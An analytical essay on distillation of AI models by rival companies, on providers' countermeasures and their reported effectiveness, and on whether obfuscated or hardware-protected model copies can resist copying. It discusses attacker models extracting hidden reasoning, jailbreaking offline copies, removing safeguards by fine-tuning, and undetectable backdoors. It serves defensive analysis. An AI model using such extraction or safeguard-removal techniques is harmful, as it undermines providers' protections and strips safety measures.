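The number of bans is weak evidence of how well they work. Anthropic reports that when it closes one account in a reseller's network, another takes its place, so a rising number of bans could mean better detection or more copying. Uren (2026) doubted that the United States could stop distillation at all in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

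The agencies also suggest altering replies to suspected copiers to make the replies less useful as training data. Unlike defences that degrade everyone's outputs, this would not affect ordinary customers as long as the provider suspected the right people. That may be hard, as Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity. The agencies add that the accused companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such tampering.

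Almost all of these measures need a server between the model and the customer, so they disappear when an owner ships an obfuscated copy.

### What the reported reductions measure

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a figure suggesting that their newer defences work very well, but the figures measure different things.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the more specific claim that safeguards restricting access to Claude's reasoning have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100. This looks like the same estimate, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is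 99%.

If so, the figure applies only to reasoning traces. Copiers who lost the traces could still have collected as many finished answers as before.

The range is also wider than it sounds, because a 90% fall leaves ten times as much as a 99% fall. If a campaign as large as the one attributed to Alibaba lost 90% of its exchanges, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as in the three campaigns that Anthropic announced in February.

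Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on real traffic, so it had to identify which customers were distillers. The count leaves out undetected distillers both before and after the change. If a known group moved to accounts Anthropic had not identified, the count would fall even though the copying continued.

In a statement of 20 November, OpenAI reported how often attackers in a test got a model to reveal protected reasoning from earlier requests. The attackers were six AI models trying a variety of approaches, according to 凤凰网. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rate as 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

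DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a summary labelled as written by software, also reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The defences it lists include classifiers that screen requests and replies, and training against attacks.

This is a large improvement on a fixed test, but an average can hide a serious gap. If a test had 500 equally common kinds of attack, and the new model blocked all but one that always worked, the average success rate would be 0.2%. A copier who discovered that attack could use it every time until the provider noticed. OpenAI also chose the attackers for its test, and the July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel.

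O'Shei describes this as an internal benchmark. It shows only how much harder it has become to extract reasoning with the attacks OpenAI tried. Anthropic's figure estimates how much reasoning known distillers still get. Neither company has reported whether student models trained on the reasoning that distillers can still extract are any worse.

### How much of rivals' progress comes from distillation

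The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it has significantly shortened development times and cut costs. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Their stated reason is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies wanted the data, and perhaps how much they expected to gain from it, but not how much better the resulting models were.

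In its June 2026 report, CNAS also considers distillation very important to Chinese developers, and argues for this in more detail. It says the accused companies are technically skilled and compete in a ruthless market, so spending this much effort on something that didn't benefit them would be "a remarkable strategic error". That is a good reason to believe distillation has some benefit, but even a modest benefit could justify the effort if collecting the data costs much less than producing equally good data in-house.

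CNAS offers further indirect evidence. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks. It also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, so developers there may be getting such data from American models.

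CNAS explains why nobody can yet measure the effect. A proper experiment would train a Chinese company's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts have neither the base model nor the company's other training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several American services. Even if they had all three, each pair of training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

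Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if coding and science are easier to copy, but so could an ordinary business decision to devote limited computing power to the skills customers pay for.

Small experiments can include a control, as Yu and colleagues did when they also trained their student model on its own outputs. Nobody has a similar control for Kimi or Qwen.

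Toner gave a more cautious account to the Senate on 22 April 2026. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and that this clearly helps them, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She argued that Chinese researchers are inventive and that American companies lose secrets in other ways too. In 2023, an attacker took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In April 2026, hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Such leaks could also help a rival, so a Chinese company's rapid advance isn't by itself a sign of distillation.

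Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he calls the quantity of data a crude measure of its effect. Researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, and he regards making good use of such data as a research problem. The experiments with R1's bare answers fit this view. A company that collects 100 billion tokens may still have to discover which of them help, and some of the resulting progress would then come from its own research.

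In *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because nearly everyone distils. He writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, and that his own institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk eventually answered, "Partly." Lambert does want providers to stop customers who use false identities or extract reasoning the providers didn't offer, which he would call abuse of access. He worries that laws against distillation would hurt American academics and small companies more than Chinese laboratories.

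If distillation is this common, it can't easily explain why some of the companies that use it have done so much better than others.

Lambert also reports that the investor and writer Kevin Xu accepts the agencies' premise but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that if Chinese developers really depend on American models, they may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term advantage but might strengthen their rivals in the long run.

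### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, whose models are often free or very cheap. Both also want government export controls. Anthropic used its February post to defend controls on advanced chips, arguing that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends in significant part on American models and so doesn't prove that the controls have failed. OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to 凤凰网. The agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership.

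Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own copyright settlement. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement may affect how much sympathy people have for Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

The providers also object on safety grounds, saying that distillation copies dangerous skills without the safeguards. In its October statement, for instance, Anthropic accused Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. The general worry is plausible, because someone copying a model for its hacking skills has no reason to include refusals to hack in the training data.

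Lambert has interests of his own, since his institute builds open models partly from other models' outputs.

Commercial interest could lead a provider to exaggerate, but its figures could also be too low, since they cover only the campaigns it detected and chose to disclose. The traffic counts are probably the most reliable part of these reports, because providers can see the requests that reach their servers. Claims about rivals' progress are much harder to support. Even though Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before the new model came out, it could see which answers MiniMax collected but not which ones MiniMax used in training or what difference they made.

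## What an obfuscated copy protects and what it gives away

An owner who ships an obfuscated copy of a model gives up the server-side defences that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on, but can still keep the weights secret. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the owner would otherwise do with the model.

Suppose three people have access to the same language model. One holds the plain weights, one holds an obfuscated copy and one has an account with a monitored online service. We assume the obfuscation is perfect, meaning the copy's code reveals nothing beyond what its answers reveal. Nobody knows how to obfuscate a language model this well, and it may be impossible, but we assume it here to show the most protection an owner could hope for.

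| | Plain weights | Perfectly obfuscated copy | Monitored online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | freely | freely, but probably much more slowly | for a fee, while the account stays open |
| Fine-tuning | yes | no, except by training a student | only with tools the provider offers |
| Removing safeguards | by editing or fine-tuning | only by finding prompts that get around them | the same, but the provider can ban users and fix flaws |
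| Reading internal activations | yes | no | no |
| Finding embedded secrets | from the weights or the answers | only from the answers | only from the answers |
| Number of queries | as many as the hardware allows | as many as the hardware allows | set by the provider |
| Privacy of queries | private | private | the provider can log them |

Anyone with the plain weights could run the obfuscator on them, so an obfuscated copy never gives its holder more than the weights would. But the holder can do almost everything a customer of the service can, without supervision. Obfuscation therefore looks good for an owner whose model has to work offline, but much worse for one who could keep the model on a server.

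### What the code no longer reveals

Plain weights are valuable partly because they are easy to modify. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three standard tools could convert ten phone models into other formats, which lets an attacker calculate gradients and so train the model or attack it efficiently. Each tool converted nine or ten of the plain models, but none could convert any model after the researchers had disguised its layers and moved its weights into the program that runs it. The disguise is imperfect, but these failures show how much a thief depends on having the weights in a usable form.

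Someone who holds the plain weights can also read the network's activations, which sometimes contain information that the answers don't. Jagielski and colleagues mention overlearning, in which a network picks up attributes of its inputs that are unrelated to its task. A network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs might also encode whether they wear glasses. A perfectly obfuscated copy would hide the activations, so its holder would have to train a student model on outputs alone, like any customer.

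Whether an embedded secret stays hidden depends on how it affects the answers. An obfuscated model could contain a 128-bit staff code or a key for signing its replies, and the holder would be no better at finding either than someone using the service. A secret instruction that influences every reply is much harder to protect, because the holder can study its effects. Customers may also dislike this secrecy, because if they can't inspect a model, they have to trust whoever made it. The paper by Kalavasis and colleagues is about backdoors that nobody can detect in an obfuscated network.

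If the obfuscated program produced only one token at a time, the holder could read all the model's reasoning, because they would have to pass each token back to the program. To hide the reasoning, the owner could obfuscate the whole process as a single program, which would be roughly 10,000 times as large for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Or the program could encrypt its unfinished reasoning before handing it over. The holder couldn't read the encrypted text but could save it and return to the same point as often as they liked.

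### Safeguards without a provider

Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Someone with the unobfuscated weights can delete the screening programs and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. An owner could obfuscate the model and its screening programs together, so that someone with the obfuscated copy couldn't separate them.

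The holder can still look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A provider might notice that many attempts from one account on its service, but it wouldn't see them on an offline copy. It can also repair its service after discovering a jailbreak, but a shipped copy keeps the flaw, so anyone who finds the prompt can publish it for every other holder to use.

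Obfuscation may still help here. Plain weights contain all of the model's knowledge, including what it was trained to withhold, and fine-tuning can make that knowledge available. A student model trained on an obfuscated copy learns only from the copy's outputs. If the copy reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the student has no explanation to learn from. But as the providers warn, the student can still learn general skills such as programming without also learning the original's refusals.

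### Queries that nobody sees

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical system for running a disguised model on a customer's device, and assumes that the customer can send any number of queries with any inputs. This is realistic because the system works without contacting the provider after the initial download.

By contrast, defenders usually recommend limiting access first. Zhao and colleagues call such limits a straightforward and effective first line of defence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats distillation as a separate problem from the theft of weights, and suggests limiting how many queries each user can make and how varied their requests can be, and rounding or shortening the probabilities that the model returns. An owner can build the rounding or shortening into an obfuscated program, but needs a server to enforce limits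 for each user.

The holder can also copy the program and sell pirated copies without being able to read the code. Ten copies on ten machines can answer ten times as many questions as one.

The privacy that protects copiers also benefits honest customers. A hospital might choose an offline model to keep patients' records private, and it would have good reason to object if the model reported its queries to the owner. The owner can't easily keep logs that would reveal copying while promising customers never to see their queries.

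Without logs, an owner could try to recognise a copied model after its release, but this isn't reliable yet. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested DuFFin, a method that scores how likely one model is to descend from another, on three students trained on a model's answers and four unrelated models. The area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen student scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, was 0.167. Guessing would give 0.5. The test was very small, with only twelve possible pairs, and DuFFin ranked the equivalent of two correctly. An owner couldn't accuse anyone based on this result. A hidden trigger like the one Ma and colleagues planted in reasoning traces would give better evidence if the copier had trained on those traces.

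### One-time programs

Obfuscation would protect behaviour much better if the program stopped working after a set number of queries. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied such programs in *One-Time Programs* (2008). A user can run a one-time program only once, on an input of their choice, and should learn nothing about the program beyond that one answer. A k-time program allows k runs.

Software alone can't limit the number of queries, because the user can restore a backup. Suppose an obfuscated model contains a counter that allows 100 queries. The user can save a copy of the program, ask 100 questions, then restore the copy and ask 100 more. Encrypting the counter doesn't help, because the user only has to copy the file, not read or change the counter. The program could check with a server before each answer, but then it would no longer work offline. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) makes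 the general point that software alone can't prevent this reuse under any assumption about hard computational problems, however strong.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore added a simple piece of hardware, the one-time memory. Each device stores two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. When the user requests one, the device sets a tamper-proof bit, releases that key and rejects every later request, so the user can never get the other key.

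A program with a three-bit input would come with three of these devices. To run it on 101, the user takes the "1" key from the first, the "0" key from the second and the "1" key from the third. The software is a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the program in which each gate's result is encrypted with the keys for that gate's inputs. The three keys let the user decrypt one result at each gate until they reach the answer. To run the program on 100 as well, they would need the "0" key from the third device, which that device will never release. Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened the original garbled-circuit method, which relied on users following the rules, to handle users who cheat.

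Garbling a language model would take an enormous amount of data, because each run needs a new garbled circuit as large as the computation. As a rough illustration, a model with 7 billion weights performs about 7 billion multiplications for each token. If each multiplication needs 100 gates and each garbled gate takes 32 bytes, the circuit for one token is about 22 terabytes.

A 2022 blog post, also titled *One-Time Programs*, explains that the special memory doesn't exist as a product, and looks for substitutes in phones and cloud services. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) instead runs the program in a protected mode of some Intel processors, where other software can't interfere. The program records its run on a security chip that the user can't reset. The same approach could allow 100 runs or a million.

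*Amulet* could include such a counter in the protected part of the main processor. The disguised weights stay in ordinary memory, where a graphics processor can use them, but each question and answer passes through the protected part. It could refuse to decode answers once the customer reached a limit, although Mao and colleagues don't propose this. The limit would hold only if the hardware could resist an attacker who owns it and has plenty of time.

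Quantum physics may offer another way to limit how often a program can be run, because quantum states generally can't be copied, so a user can't back up a program stored in one. But if an answer is predictable, a user with a quantum computer can read it almost without disturbing the state, reverse the computation and ask something else. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) therefore studies programs whose answers are partly random, and a language model that samples its words is one such program.

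Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* to programs that remember earlier queries, with restricted access to a powerful AI model as an example. Their program could run offline for up to k steps, and its size would barely grow with k. It would also stop users from returning to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing differently. But the security proof assumes an idealised black box that everyone can query. Liu and colleagues suggest approximating this box with indistinguishability obfuscation, so the owner would need a practical form of that obfuscation and the customer would need a quantum computer.

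### What it would cost to distil an obfuscated copy

If nothing limits the number of queries, a copier's main obstacle is the cost of running the program. Suppose a copier wants 10 million exchanges, fewer than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. At 2,000 tokens each, that makes 20 billion tokens. If running the model costs an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the training data costs $20,000. The table also shows the cost if obfuscation makes the program a thousand or a million times slower and the cost rises in proportion.

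| Slowdown | One exchange | 10,000 exchanges | 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0.002 | $20 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 times | $2 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000,000 times | $2,000 | $20 million | $20 billion |

A millionfold slowdown would make a single reply cost $2,000, which would stop nearly anyone from collecting 10 million exchanges or from using the model honestly. Even a thousandfold slowdown would make each reply cost $2, which is a lot for a chatbot's answer.

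The middle column matters because some copiers need much less data. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5 mini, and *s1* trained a student on only 1,000 examples. At a thousandfold slowdown, 1,000 exchanges would cost $2,000. Reasoning traces can be far longer than 2,000 tokens, which would raise the price, but the owner of an obfuscated copy would presumably hide the traces.

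A student trained on the answers runs at normal speed, which gives even an honest customer a reason to distil. Suppose a business needs 30 million exchanges, which would cost $60 million on a copy that runs a thousand times slower. The business could instead spend $20 million on 10 million exchanges, pay to train a student on them, and let the student handle the 30 million for about $60,000, provided that the student was good enough and as cheap to run as the unobfuscated model. Ignoring the cost of training, distillation starts to save money once the business needs slightly more exchanges than the student needs for training. This is true at either slowdown in the table, so making the copy slower keeps the incentive in place and increases the amount that a heavy user can save.

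Cryptographic obfuscation would also be slower than these slowdowns suggest. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write in the abstract of *Diamond iO* (2025, revised June 2026) that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical". They removed one major bottleneck, and estimate that the step they improved now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. If that step took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 30 million billion years.

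In *MachinaIO*, a proposal from the same project, Sora and Enrico describe a plan to obfuscate only a small part of the program. The holder would run the model in encrypted form, using fully homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on data without decrypting it. The holder would then give the encrypted answer to a small obfuscated program, along with a proof of having followed the correct steps. The small program would check the proof and decrypt the answer. Without this check, the holder could submit the encrypted weights and have the program decrypt them.

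In June 2025, their implementation could handle only a few bits of input, while the proofs they had in mind took more than 10 kilobytes. In its *Machina iO* roadmap for 2026, PSE aims to handle inputs of at least 64 bits, enough for eight characters of plain English text.

Hardware-based protection is much faster. *Amulet* made models up to the size of GPT-2 run 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than without protection. With a 4.8-fold slowdown, the 10 million exchanges would cost $96,000, which both customers and copiers could afford.

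### How much the hidden weights are worth

Designers of practical schemes generally admit that they don't prevent attacks that query the model. Mao and colleagues say that stopping such attacks is not their goal, and that doing so is hard because the attacks only require the model to work normally. They aim to ensure that the attacker learns nothing beyond what queries reveal. *ModelObfuscator* reports the same limitation but adds that these attacks are less effective than those that use the weights.

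In *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) consider it inadequate to lock the weights of a neural network built into a chip behind a secret key, because anyone who buys a working chip can distil the network. They propose rounding the network's scores so that the top label stays the same but the other scores become less informative. On small image classifiers, this lowered the accuracy of copies by at least 15%. But copies trained on only the top label were more accurate than copies trained on the rounded scores. A copier given rounded scores could therefore discard everything except the top label and probably get the more accurate copy, so the rounding seems to protect the network only from copiers who don't think of this.

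In a review of related work, Jagielski and colleagues remark that extraction calls the cryptographic protection of weights into question. They mention obfuscation, which they call unrealised, as a way to release a program that people could query as often as they liked. They contrast it with secure multiparty computation, in which the owner and the customer compute each answer together without the owner revealing the weights or the customer revealing the question. Because the owner takes part in every query, they can count queries or stop answering them without knowing what the customer asked, but they have to stay online.

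For small classifiers, the remark is well supported. Jagielski and colleagues used their extracted copies to design images that fooled the originals every time. An obfuscated spam filter or face scanner of similar size would let an attacker practise fooling it in private, even if its code were unreadable. The evidence is weaker for large language models, since nobody has recovered all the weights of one from its answers, and models trained on those answers are often clearly worse than the original.

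An experiment on language and image models gives some idea of how much hiding the weights protects a model. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that an owner had adapted from public ones. They compared an attacker who had the adapted weights with one who had only the public model, and gave each at most about 1% of the original training examples. The attacker with the adapted weights ended up with a model that was, on average, 1.46 times as accurate. At that ratio, if the attacker with only the public model reached 60% accuracy, the one with the adapted weights would reach about 88%.

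That is a large advantage, but the comparison favours protection. One task had 393,000 training examples, so 1% is only about 3,900. Someone with an offline copy could use it to label all 393,000, or any similar collection, and train the public model on the results. This would probably shrink the gap a lot, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

They also showed that several existing schemes provide even less protection. These schemes shuffle and rescale the columns of each weight matrix, or hide the weights by adding numbers with a simple structure. The directions of the columns mostly survive, which leaves the weights open to the kind of matching ArrowMatch uses. If a scheme regularly changes how it hides the weights, the attacker can compare several versions and work out what was added. With this attack, they built models that were 1.45 times as accurate as the one built without the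 weights, almost as accurate as models built from the unprotected weights. Their own improved scheme reduced the ratio to 1.00, but they tested it only against an attack designed for the older schemes.

### Where obfuscation still pays

Obfuscation is most useful when honest customers need few answers and a copier needs many. Suppose a hospital consults an obfuscated model on 200 difficult cases a year, and each answer costs $2 because of a thousandfold slowdown. The hospital would pay $400 a year, while a copier who needed 10 million answers would pay $20 million. A busy customer service department would be a much worse fit, since it might need nearly as many answers as the copier.

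The slowdown can also make an imitation outdated by the time it is finished. If a reply normally takes 10 seconds, it would take 2.8 hours at a thousandfold slowdown. Collecting 10 million replies would then take about 32 years on 100 machines, or nearly four months on 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a successor by late November, so a copier working at even the faster pace would end up imitating an old model. But collecting 10,000 replies would take 100 machines only 12 days. An owner who relies on delay therefore needs to know roughly how many replies it takes to train a useful imitation, and needs customers who don't mind waiting hours for a reply.

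A student can remain incomplete however long the copier waits. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) uses a game to define how closely a student resembles its teacher. A judge questions one of the two models without knowing which, and tries to identify it. The student passes if judges can do little better than guess, but the result holds only for a stated range of prompts, number of questions and amount of computing power. A student might pass on everyday engineering questions and still fail on a rare fault in a jet engine, which could be the reason customers pay for the original. The copier can still query the obfuscated original about the rare fault, but they can't fine-tune that behaviour, run it at normal speed or include it in a model of their own.
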